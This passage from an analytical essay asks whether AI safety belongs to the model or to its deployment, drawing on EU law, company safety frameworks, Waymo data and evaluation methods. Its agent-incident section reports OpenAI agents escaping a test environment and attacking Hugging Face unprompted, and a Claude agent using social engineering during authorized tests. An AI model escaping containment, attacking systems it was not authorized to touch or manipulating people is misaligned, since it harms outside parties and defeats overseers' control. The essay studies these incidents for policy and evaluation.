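None of these figures measures harm, since one exploited flaw may expose thousands of companies and another only one. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) therefore urges security teams to decide what to repair first by checking whether attackers are using a flaw, which of their machines it exposes and how much an attack would cost the business. These are close to the questions in the disaster researchers' formula, and security teams cannot answer any of them from a score for the flaw alone.

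Most software flaws existed before anyone found them, and a company can repair a flaw only once it knows about it, so a doubling of recorded flaws does not mean that software has become twice as dangerous either. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in July a VulnCheck researcher judged that AI was so far helping people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them. The hospital table treated capability and protection as separate, but a stronger model can also move hospitals from the left column to the right if their suppliers use it before criminals do and the hospitals install the repairs. The same capability could then raise or lower the number of break-ins, depending on who acts first.

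### What a harmed person loses

Murray and colleagues measure all harm in dollars, although they acknowledge that cyberattacks can kill people. Dollar figures are convenient for adding up damage, but they capture little of what happens to a particular person. The ICF describes this more fully, as does the capability approach, a theory of welfare from the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum.

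Ransomware might shut down the clinic where a warehouse worker is being treated for a broken hip. If the clinic cancels two months of her physiotherapy and she cannot return to work, an ICF coder could record the closed clinic as a severe barrier under health services (e580.3) and her absence from work as a complete restriction of participation (d850.4). Coders elsewhere would recognize both categories.

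Sen uses "functionings" to mean the things a person does and the states they are in, such as working or being well fed. A person's capability is their real freedom to achieve these. (Here the word refers to a person's opportunities, not an AI's skills.) Sen's best-known example compares someone who is fasting with someone who is starving. Both go without food, but only the person who is fasting could choose to eat, so their capabilities differ even though a record of their functioning would look the same.

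The difference matters for the man whose companion chatbot keeps him talking until four in the morning. Suppose he has stopped seeing his friends. The ICF would count this as a restriction if it stemmed from his health, but would not cover it if he simply preferred the chatbot. Sen and Nussbaum would ask whether he could still go back to his friends if he wanted to. If they have drifted away, he has lost that option. His saying he is content doesn't settle the matter because, as both thinkers warn, people often adjust their wishes to what is available.

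The capability approach also covers losses that the ICF leaves out because they are unrelated to health, such as savings lost to an AI-assisted fraud. It can also explain unequal harm. Sen observed that people differ in how well they can turn the same resource into something of value, so a bicycle gives no mobility to someone who cannot ride it. Similarly, the clients in Kempermann and colleagues' study received the same advice but did not have the same means of using it safely.

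The ICF has no entry for what Sen calls capability, just as it has none for an AI agent's contextual capability. Capability in Sen's sense is also hard to measure, because an investigator can find out whether the warehouse worker is back at work but has to judge which options she has and did not take. Sen deliberately gave no fixed list of capabilities. Nussbaum published a list of ten, including bodily health, relationships with others and control over one's environment, but it has no severity scale like the ICF's. Restriction of participation is therefore easier to record in a report on an AI incident. The investigator could then ask whether the person had any acceptable alternative, and would need the answer to distinguish the man who has lost his friends from the one who is tired of his.

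## Can a model be judged safe without naming its deployment?

A hospital that has patched its software may withstand an attack that would close a neighboring hospital, and a client with a secure job can follow advice that would leave another client unable to pay the rent. A developer that calls a model safe before release doesn't know which hospitals and clients the model will affect. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that, with a few exceptions, asking whether an AI is safe is meaningful only in a specified context.

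### An ordinary email

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful attachment or web page. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click on a link, as many honest emails do. The harm comes from what the link opens, which the criminal never has to show the model. A model asked for an email about a deadline may therefore have the same information whether the request comes from an honest user or a criminal. To be sure of refusing every phishing email, it would have to refuse to write any emails.

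This problem would remain even if developers stopped all jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers might manage that. A model that always followed its rules would still write the email, because nothing in the request breaks them.

They find the same pattern in biology, where most of a would-be terrorist's questions would be about ordinary laboratory work. They also cite research on social media in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A propagandist could therefore use a model that writes only accurate summaries and add the misleading context separately.

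If the model lacks the necessary information, the main defenses have to be placed where that information is available. An email scanner can examine the attachment, and a browser can check the link against a list of malicious sites. A company that hosts a model can also review an account's past queries, since several hundred queries reveal more about a user's purpose than one.

A developer could instead try to give the model more context. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that extensive access to a user's personal information would help a model judge intent. But such access would violate the security principle of least privilege, which is to give a program no more access than its task requires, and would create a new way for personal data to leak.

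### Marginal risk

Narayanan and Kapoor want evaluators to measure a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk its release adds to what people already face from existing models and other technology:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Both quantities depend on existing defenses, so a developer can't calculate the difference from a benchmark score. Narayanan, Kapoor and other researchers applied the idea to open models. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws but substantial for nonconsensual sexual images.

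As in uplift trials, the result depends on what evaluators compare the model with. If each new model added 5 percent to the expected damage from cyberattacks, comparisons with the previous model would always show a small marginal risk, but after ten releases the damage would be 63 percent higher (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Comparing every release with the expected damage at a fixed date would reveal the increase.

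The result can also go out of date quickly. The low rating for flaw-finding dates from early 2024, and since then AI has helped double the number of software flaws recorded each year. Even an assessment that starts from the deployment therefore needs evidence about what the newest models can do.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept this. They want red teams, testers who act as attackers, to give early warning of new abilities, such as carrying out a whole cyberattack from searching social media to hiding the traces. They don't want red teams to ask whether someone can misuse a model, because the answer is always yes. They would also give the job to outsiders, because a developer would have an incentive not to look. If it found that its model could carry out such an attack, it might have no way to prevent it, and would then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a hacking tool.

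### The exceptions and O'Keefe's reply

The 2024 essay is mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument applies less strongly to bias, accidents and malicious instructions hidden in text that a model processes. They also think it makes sense to study a model on its own when the worry is that people will rely on false legal or medical advice. Within misuse, they make an exception for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

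They originally listed sexual images of non-consenting adults as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person in the image consented. They still think refusing all requests for nude images is worthwhile, because users would lose far less than if the model refused all requests for emails. The correction weakens their general argument, since it shows that a safeguard in the model can be worth having even when the model lacks the context.

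Cullen O'Keefe, who writes a newsletter on AI and law, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in May 2024 with *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. O'Keefe found some of their points important and others incorrect. O'Keefe thinks some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This is a claim about where to put safeguards, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's title is about what safety depends on. The two claims can both be right, just as a car's safety depends partly on the road but its manufacturer can still improve the brakes.

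A simple calculation shows when a safeguard in the model makes sense. Let p be the share of a certain kind of request that comes from attackers, H the harm from answering an attacker, and B the benefit from answering an honest user. Refusing all such requests does more good than harm if

p × H > (1 − p) × B

Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from an attacker, and set B to 1. If a phishing email does 100 times as much harm as an honest email does good, the left side is 0.1 and the right side is 0.999, so the model should write the email. If the request is for help making a virus more contagious, the harm might be a million times the benefit. The left side is then 1,000, so the model should refuse, even though it has no more information about the user than before.

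Here H has to be the marginal harm, because a refusal prevents little harm if the attacker can get the same answer elsewhere. Attackers can also split a dangerous task into innocent-looking questions, which lowers p for each one. Refusal is therefore the better choice under this calculation for only a few kinds of request, but these include some of the most dangerous.

Some safeguards also work only if they are in the model. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) describes how developers change a model's training, often by filtering the data, to keep it from acquiring knowledge that could enable biological harm. Unlike a content filter, this protection is part of the weights, so someone who steals them gets a model that never learned the material. The thief could try to teach it that material, so the protection isn't permanent. This is still a good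 reason to prefer O'Keefe's "sometimes" to a rule with a few exceptions.

### When the harmful act starts with an agent

The phishing argument assumes a user who hides a bad purpose from the model. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes several such incidents, in which models acted against real systems without specific authorization. In one, an agent running Anthropic's Claude used social engineering (manipulating people to get past security) during cybersecurity tests that the UK's AI Security Institute had permitted.

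The Hugging Face agents had context that a model asked to write a phishing email lacks. No user had hidden the purpose of the work from them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) quotes a message that one agent sent before it escaped: "We are stuck. Perhaps answer online?" Developers can try to train a model not to attack outside systems and can test whether the training worked, so a safeguard in the model could plausibly have helped.

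It might not have been enough, because a model can have the context and still not act on it. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) reports a test of 12 models in which a change in the situation made a normally safe action harmful. For example, an assistant that rightly locks a door against an intruder might keep it locked after a fire starts. The models were 17.4 percentage points more likely to persist with the old action in safety tasks than in ordinary common-sense tasks. Many did so even though they had correctly predicted the consequences. A model that behaves safely in one test may therefore fail in a slightly different setting.

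The incident also depended on the setting, since the test environment had a way out and the supposedly isolated agents could exchange messages. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of a "normal accident" to AI agents. A normal accident is a failure that becomes inevitable when a system's parts interact in complex ways and depend closely on one another. Singhal objects to the phrase "went rogue" because it leaves out the people who trained the model, connected it to tools and set the limits it broke. Singhal also distinguishes security, which enforces a policy that its owner wrote, from safety, which requires the risk from the whole system to be low enough for society to tolerate. For example, locking a gun in a cabinet makes it secure, but making a society safe from guns takes laws, training and customs.

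Singhal is right that a developer remains responsible for what its model does, but that doesn't mean evaluators should examine the model less closely. Singhal also points out that a flaw in one set of weights reaches every deployment at once unless something downstream catches it, which is a strong reason to check the weights for flaws first.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor had already discussed AI systems that act against their users' intentions, and they placed the primary defense against these downstream as well. They expected organizations to give a system power over important decisions only after it had proved reliable in less critical work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained access that nobody had granted them, so this safeguard did not apply. Their other proposal, better security for the systems under attack, holds up well, because repairing a flaw stops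 both agents and criminals from exploiting it.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published two months before the break-in, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting access to models is a brittle defense because it relies on a single chokepoint and adversaries can catch up within months. They prefer resilience, which spreads defenses across society, but accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. O'Keefe argued in 2024 that widespread access to a technology can increase risk even if the technology favors defense, for instance if criminals start using it before hospitals do.

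Safeguards in the model therefore matter more for agents than for phishing, but evaluators still can't judge an agent's actions without knowing the setting. Whether deleting a file is helpful or harmful, for example, depends on whether its owner asked for it. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) proposes measuring an agent's competence, restraint and resistance to manipulation separately, all under realistic conditions. A single refusal score would not show whether an agent had become safer only by becoming useless. Measuring restraint requires a record of what the agent had permission to do, which is a fact about its deployment.

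### The same robot in two buildings

Safety engineers have long assessed machines in the place where people will use them. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety, and uses "upstream" safety for assessing a general-purpose model by its abilities, before anyone has chosen an application. The paper illustrates the difference with a humanoid robot. In a care home, the robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance workers, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach.

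Downstream engineers write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a defined environment. For a self-driving car, that environment is the operational design domain: the road layouts, speed limits, weather and other conditions in which its makers intend it to drive. A car that is safe in France may need new evidence for Germany if the road signs differ.

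The two traditions also work with very different failure rates. Downstream engineers may require unsafe failures to occur at most once in a million operations, while upstream evaluations have found jailbreaks with success rates in the tens of percent. McDermid and colleagues say that whether such a rate is acceptable depends on the use. A jailbreak that changes the dose from a syringe pump could kill, while one that makes a recipe assistant swear does little damage.

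A deployer can add checks. If two independent checks each miss one dangerous output in ten, together they miss one in a hundred. But if both run on the same model, they may miss the same outputs, in which case the second check adds nothing. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. To rule it out, the deployer needs information about the models as well as the setting.

Whether a robotaxi is judged safe can depend heavily on its operational design domain. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety." Three cars had entered a construction closure on 5 November, and another had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept providing more than half a million rides a week on other streets. In Waymo's own analysis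 of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

The good average and the freeway ban are compatible. Suppose that 1 percent of the miles were in construction zones, where the cars crashed twice as often as people, and that they crashed 82 percent less often everywhere else. If people crash at the same rate in both places, the cars' overall rate relative to theirs would be

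0.99 × 0.18 + 0.01 × 2 ≈ 0.20

The company could still truthfully report 80 percent fewer crashes. These shares are invented, and Waymo says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but the calculation shows why a regulator would want results for each setting.

Outside researchers have found large differences between cities. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the advantage was 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and only 35 percent in San Francisco. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that even good figures are hard to interpret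 because Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles. He also noted that remote staff help the cars when they have problems, so the crash record doesn't reflect the software alone.

Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they can return to California's freeways. The regulators found the fault by looking at a particular setting, but much of the repair will probably be in the driving software. That fits both Narayanan and Kapoor's view of what safety depends on and O'Keefe's view of where to intervene. Waymo has an advantage over developers that publish their models' weights, because it runs its own fleet and could take its cars off freeways across the country.

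### A part assessed out of context

Car engineers sometimes have to assess a part before they know which car it will go into. The international standard ISO 26262 lets them treat it as a "safety element out of context". They state assumptions about how carmakers will use the part and show that it is safe if those assumptions hold. Each carmaker then checks that its design satisfies the assumptions.

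McDermid and colleagues think judging safety without a named deployment is harder than it sounds. One of them advised on a flat electric motor that a carmaker might put in every wheel, on the rear axle and at each front wheel, or only at the back. The effect of a failure depends on the arrangement. If the only motor on an axle stops, the car loses power, but if the motor in one wheel stops, the car may pull to one side. The engineers have to analyze every arrangement, which is more complex than analyzing one specific car.

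A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor. If its settings differed in just 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether it can send email or whether a person approves its actions, there would be more than a million combinations (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), too many for any developer to test.

The device can still offer a middle position if the developer narrows its claim. The developer might say that a model is safe for answering billing questions if the model can read accounts but not change them, a person approves every refund, and the deployer repeats certain tests after each update. A bank or a phone company could check these conditions. The developer would have to describe the deployment but not name it. The ICF's coders do something similar when they record the environment in which they assessed a person's capacity.

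McDermid and colleagues compare the device to existing evaluations of AI models, but a score alone lacks the list of conditions that a deployer would have to check. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) explains the gap with the formula

B = f(M, S, C)

Here B is the behavior of the deployed system, M the model's weights, S the scaffolding, and C the context, including the users and whoever oversees the system. A test with one prompt and one set of tools holds S fixed and leaves out most of C. The paper proposes that every claim about a model's alignment should specify the level at which evaluators collected the evidence, so that nobody mistakes a result about single responses for one about a deployed product.

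Stated conditions are useful only if somebody keeps to them. A bank has reason to do so, but a thief with a copy of the weights does not. An agent may also break a condition itself, as OpenAI's agents did when they escaped from the test environment. In these cases, the developer needs a claim that holds for every value of S and C. Safety researchers call this an inability argument: the model could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. This is the same upper bound that makes testing the model alone attractive. McDermid and colleagues doubt how strong such an argument can be while nobody fully understands how the models work. Because harnesses keep improving, a developer that relies on inability has to keep testing the weights for as long as anyone has a copy.

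## Where do laws and company safety rules place the risk?

Lawmakers must decide whether risk belongs to a model or to its deployment, because their rules have to specify what particular companies must do. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places risk in both. Its duties for AI systems depend on what the company intends the system to be used for, while its duties for general-purpose models depend mainly on how capable the model is.

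### Systems and their intended purpose

Under *Article 6* of the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if an outside body has to check the product before sale. It can also have a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure and hiring.

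Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, which *Article 3* defines as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. If two companies build products on the same model, one to rank job applicants and the other to suggest recipes, only the first product is high-risk.

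A system on the Annex III list is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only "a narrow procedural task". A program that converts résumés to a standard format might be exempt. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

The Commission published draft guidelines on these rules in May 2026. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk under the guidelines. A system is high-risk under Annex III only if it is intended for a listed use, and it then counts as high-risk even before anyone uses it. In *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, datalawgy notes that a provider can't avoid this classification just by adding a disclaimer.

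An intended purpose describes a plan, so it is neither capacity nor performance in the ICF's sense. The Act defines performance differently, as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose". A good test result could therefore demonstrate performance under EU law, although an ICF coder would treat it as evidence of capacity.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but technical standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

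### Models and their high-impact capabilities

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models start with what a model can do. Under Article 51, a model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3 defines as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The definition does not mention a user, a tool or a target.

The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, would just cross the line:

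6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵

A developer can do this calculation before running any test, so the rule is easy to apply. But the rule measures what went into a model rather than what the model can do, and a better harness can raise a model's scores without further training.

The definition also compares models with a norm that moves, as the ICF's scale would if evaluators used it to score AI. As the most advanced models improve, an older model could stop matching them and no longer count as having high-impact capabilities, although it would be just as useful to a criminal as before. The computing threshold has the opposite problem because it stays fixed while training runs grow. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced with the code in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*,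 they cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the threshold within a few years.

Benchmarks could replace the computing threshold. The EU's Joint Research Centre published a proposal in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* to combine scores from a diverse set of benchmarks into a simpler measure of capability. This would measure ability more directly than the amount of computing does, but regulators would need to specify the harness, as the ARC-AGI-3 results show.

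The setting matters again when the European Commission decides whether to designate a model whose "capabilities or an impact" are equivalent to those of a high-impact model. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider, including the tools the model can access and its number of registered users. The annex, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

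It is less clear how far a model's reach alone can count as a source of systemic risk. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks "through reach, scalability, or scaffolding". *Recital 110*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, likewise says that systemic risk increases with both capabilities and reach. But Article 3 limits systemic risk to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, and the code's lead drafters want the Commission to enforce the duties only for risks specific to frontier models. On their reading, a chatbot with mediocre capabilities and 50 million users would probably be exempt.

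### What the Code of Practice separates

Developers can show that they meet their duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The code's safety chapter lists possible sources of systemic risk under three headings.

| Heading | Number of sources | Examples |
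|---|---|---|
| Model capabilities | 14 | Cyberattack skills, evading human oversight, using tools |
| Model propensities | 10 | Misalignment with human intent, discriminatory bias, "colluding" with other AI |
| Model affordances and other sources | 13 | Access to tools, number of users, ease of theft |

The Code therefore separates what a model can do, what it tends to do and what its surroundings allow. It puts the ability to use tools in the first group and access to tools in the third, so a developer could describe a model that can write email but has no mail account. The third group mixes facts about deployment, such as the number of users, with facts that are partly about the model's weights, such as how easily someone can remove its guardrails. It also includes the vulnerability of the environment that the model might affect, such as the unpatched software in the hospital example.

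Developers who sign the Code can drop much of this detail when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. For the main risks, they must define tiers "in terms of model capabilities", and they may add propensities or estimates of risk. In the 100-hospital example, such a tier would distinguish the weaker model from the stronger one but could leave out whether the hospitals had repaired their software. Capabilities are a practical basis for the tiers because tiers have to be measurable, and before release a developer can measure a capability much more easily than the state of every hospital's software. Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of harm and allow a safety margin, so the setting can still affect the decision.

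The Code is more specific about the setting of tests. Although its safety chapter applies to models and not systems, evaluators must elicit capabilities as skillfully as the attackers in their risk scenarios would, and must test with the tools and scaffolding they expect customers to use. These two setups can differ greatly. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with an outside team's harness than with OpenAI's ordinary product settings.

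The Code requires a company protecting its model weights from theft to consider outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. For elicitation, each company instead works from the attackers in its own scenarios, so two companies could follow the same rule and test against very different attackers.

Before release, the company sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model "fully elicited". This is the closest the EU rules come to the ICF's comparison of performance with capacity, although both risks are estimates, not records of what happened in use. The company must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would fail. It gives these to the AI Office, which does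 not deploy the model, whereas car engineers who assess a part out of context give similar assumptions to the carmaker, who has to check them.

### A ban that uses both approaches

An EU ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, began to apply on 2 December 2026. The ban applies to any provider that sells a system for this purpose. It applies to the provider of a general image generator only if the system's design, training or capabilities make such material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A company or public body that uses someone else's system breaks the ban only if it uses the system to make such material.

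The amendment's preamble states that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to make images. The ban forbids them to sell that ability without adequate protection. It also applies only if the outcome is possible "without requiring significant technical modification", so it would probably apply if a simple prompt could get around a filter, but not if a stranger had to retrain the model extensively. This limits the affordances that a provider has to consider, whereas the idea of absolute capability has no such limit.

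Narayanan and Kapoor had conceded that a model can't tell whether the person in an image consented. The preamble addresses this partly outside the model, by stating that a provider that intends its system for such images should distribute it in a way that lets people collect and prove consent. The law thus calls for safeguards both in the model and outside it, as O'Keefe recommended, although it is too early to know how well they will work.

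### What triggers a company's own rules

Anthropic published the first company framework for severe AI risks in September 2023, defining levels of capability and the protections each would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks and says that such frameworks helped shape the EU's AI Act and state laws in California and New York.

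The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists the versions of their safety rules that companies were using in November 2025. Here is one threshold from each of four companies, paraphrased from those versions.

| Company and version | Threshold | What it names |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 | The model can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | An ability |
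| OpenAI, 2 | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | An ability in the hands of a described user |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 | The model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, in scenarios involving weapons of mass destruction | A described user and an outcome |
| Meta, 1.1 | The model would uniquely enable a scenario that could end in catastrophe, and Meta could not mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | An outcome in a named deployment |

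Anthropic's threshold is the closest to a property of the model, but it still refers to a job. The ICF classes a job under participation, and an agent that passed every research test might still fail at the job because it could not work with colleagues. Anthropic can at least check whether this happens, because the job and the colleagues are in-house.

OpenAI's threshold requires evidence about uplift, the extra help a model gives. OpenAI uses automated tests as an early indication and can follow them with deeper studies, including trials with people. It measures uplift against the tools available in 2021, a fixed baseline that prevents the risk from growing unnoticed in small steps.

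Google DeepMind and Meta need more than test results to assess risk. Google DeepMind runs early-warning evaluations to raise an alert before a model reaches the threshold, but no test of a model can show how much harm to expect in the world. To estimate that harm, the company needs a risk model that includes the number of attackers and their chances of success, like the one Murray and colleagues built for cyberattacks. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and works backward to what a model would have to contribute. Because its threshold includes the word "uniquely", it depends on marginal risk, so the same model could reach the threshold one year and fall below it the next, once other models offered the same help.

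A threshold based on an ability is easier to test than one based on an outcome, and it leaves the company less room for judgment. But a company could cross it without creating much danger, or create danger without crossing it, so a threshold based on an outcome is closer to what people care about.

Anthropic has since reorganized its framework. The version that took effect on 8 July 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), centers on recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with notes on the company's earlier safety levels in an appendix. Anthropic says the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, has been able to request outside review of the reports since April 2026. A risk report can cover safeguards and deployment as well as ability, but outsiders can more easily check whether a company kept a promise tied to a threshold than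 whether it weighed a risk properly. GovAI thinks it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow in practice.

### Testing the same application in three settings

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took another approach with Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a program it announced in May 2024. ARIA evaluators examine an application in three ways, without setting a danger level. In model testing, they check whether it does what its developer claims. In red teaming, testers try to make it misbehave. In field testing, people use it as they ordinarily would.

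NIST chose harmless tasks for the pilot. In one, a chatbot had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, as a safe stand-in for a system that must be helpful while protecting confidential information. The other two were planning meals and giving travel advice.

ARIA's tests all have the same subject, the application, whereas the three layers that Weidinger and colleagues proposed do not. The tests change who uses the application and why, much as an ICF coder keeps the person the same and changes the surroundings. If a chatbot withheld secret information in model testing but disclosed it in the field, the evaluators would know that something about ordinary use had made the difference, and they could read the conversations to find out what.

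ARIA would be less informative about the gravest risks, because evaluators can't give the public a system that might help build a weapon to see what happens. Even the field test uses tasks set by NIST, so it is closer to everyday use than a benchmark is, but not the same.

### Who owes which duty

When a model and its setting together cause harm, a regulator has to decide which company must fix it. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. They found 83 definitions for AI systems and only 43 for AI models, counting related terms in both cases, and many left the boundary between model and system unclear. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and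 outputs.

Sun and colleagues use real disputes to show why it matters whether a problem lies in the model or in the rest of the system. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed them and not the underlying model's developer because it found that other parts of the system had drawn out the behavior. AlienChat's developers could change those parts. In Italy, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train it. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures for users. These changed the system, but the personal data may have remained in the model's weights.

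The proposed definitions would also settle a case that Sharkey and colleagues describe, in which a model can carry out cyberattacks only when its built-in prompt contains a hacking tool's manual. The company that added the manual would have changed the system but not the model. That is a good reason to make this company test the result, since the model's developer may not know that the prompt exists. The EU's Code separates model from system less sharply. It counts versions with different tools as versions of the same model, so a developer that offers those versions itself can't ignore the tools.

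Under the AI Act, duties can also move when the intended purpose changes. If a software firm buys a general office assistant and sells it as a tool for ranking job applicants, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. Under the 2026 amendment, the original provider must give the firm the necessary documentation, describe known failures and allow technical access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The firm would then be responsible for a system it might not be able to examine properly. A separate rule partly fills this gap by requiring suppliers of components for a high-risk system, including models, to agree in writing on the information and access they will provide.

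### What falls between the two routes

Use-based rules work best for products with one clear job. CEE Legal Matters asks what the intended purpose of a system like ChatGPT could be, since people can use it for almost anything. A criminal who uses a writing assistant for phishing doesn't change what its provider intended. Unforeseen behavior is even harder for these rules to cover. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and no list of intended uses would have included that attack.

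The model rules might not have applied to those agents either. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research or development before putting them on the market. Signatories to the Code promise to assess risks during development too, but signing it is voluntary.

Rules based on the most advanced capabilities can also miss harm that needs no unusual ability. The companion chatbot that keeps a lonely man talking until four in the morning may run on a modest model, and companionship is not one of the uses in Annex III. He presumably knows that he is talking to an AI, but making that clear might be the provider's main duty to him, unless the chatbot manipulates him in a way that the Act bans or the Commission designates its model because of its reach.

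## What would an evaluation record in the ICF's form look like, and would it work?

The EU's Code of Practice separates capabilities, propensities and affordances, but it has no shorthand for how one result changes with the setting. An ICF code records this in three or four digits. Evaluators could try the same with AI results by rating how far each one falls short of complete success on the ICF's scale: 0 for up to 4 percent, 1 for 5 to 24, 2 for 25 to 49, 3 for 50 to 95, and 4 for anything higher.

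### A reasoning test

According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026 in the standard harness and 100 percent in the harness adapted to OpenAI's models.

Standard harness: 100 − 70.3 = 29.7, code 2

Adapted harness: 100 − 100 = 0, code 0

ICF coders write performance first, then capacity without assistance, then capacity with assistance. The games are a test, so there is no performance to record. The World Health Organization tells coders to leave an unused position blank. If the adapted harness counts as assistance, the entry is "playing unfamiliar games ._20". Anyone who knows the ICF could tell from this entry that the adapted harness removed a moderate limitation.

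The digits also leave out a lot of detail. The earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard harness and 99.9 percent in the adapted one, according to Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, so its entry would also be ._20. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent in the official harness and 38.3 percent after OpenAI changed two settings. Both results get a 3, so the record would show no effect from a change that almost tripled the score. The same can happen with dangerous skills. Willison also reports that Sol scored 30.3 percent on the security benchmark ExploitGym and that Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 42.4 percent, and both of these results get a 3 too.

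Astra's 2 also doesn't mean what a 2 means in the ICF, because it measures the shortfall from a perfect score, while the ICF's scale gives an ordinary person a 0. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games, and that 52 percent shortfall would count as a "severe" limitation. Measured against the average tester, Astra would get a 0 in both harnesses. The comparison is rough because official scores come from unpublished games, but it shows why the WHO wants users to calibrate the bands against population standards.

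### Medical advice, with two subjects

The Oxford trial's two main figures, 94.9 percent for the chatbots alone and under 34.5 percent for the people who used them, would give a 1 and a 3. These figures describe different subjects, so the record needs a separate entry for each subject instead of a single entry, ".31".

| Subject | Setting | Named or mentioned a relevant condition | Shortfall | Digit |
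|---|---|---|---|---|
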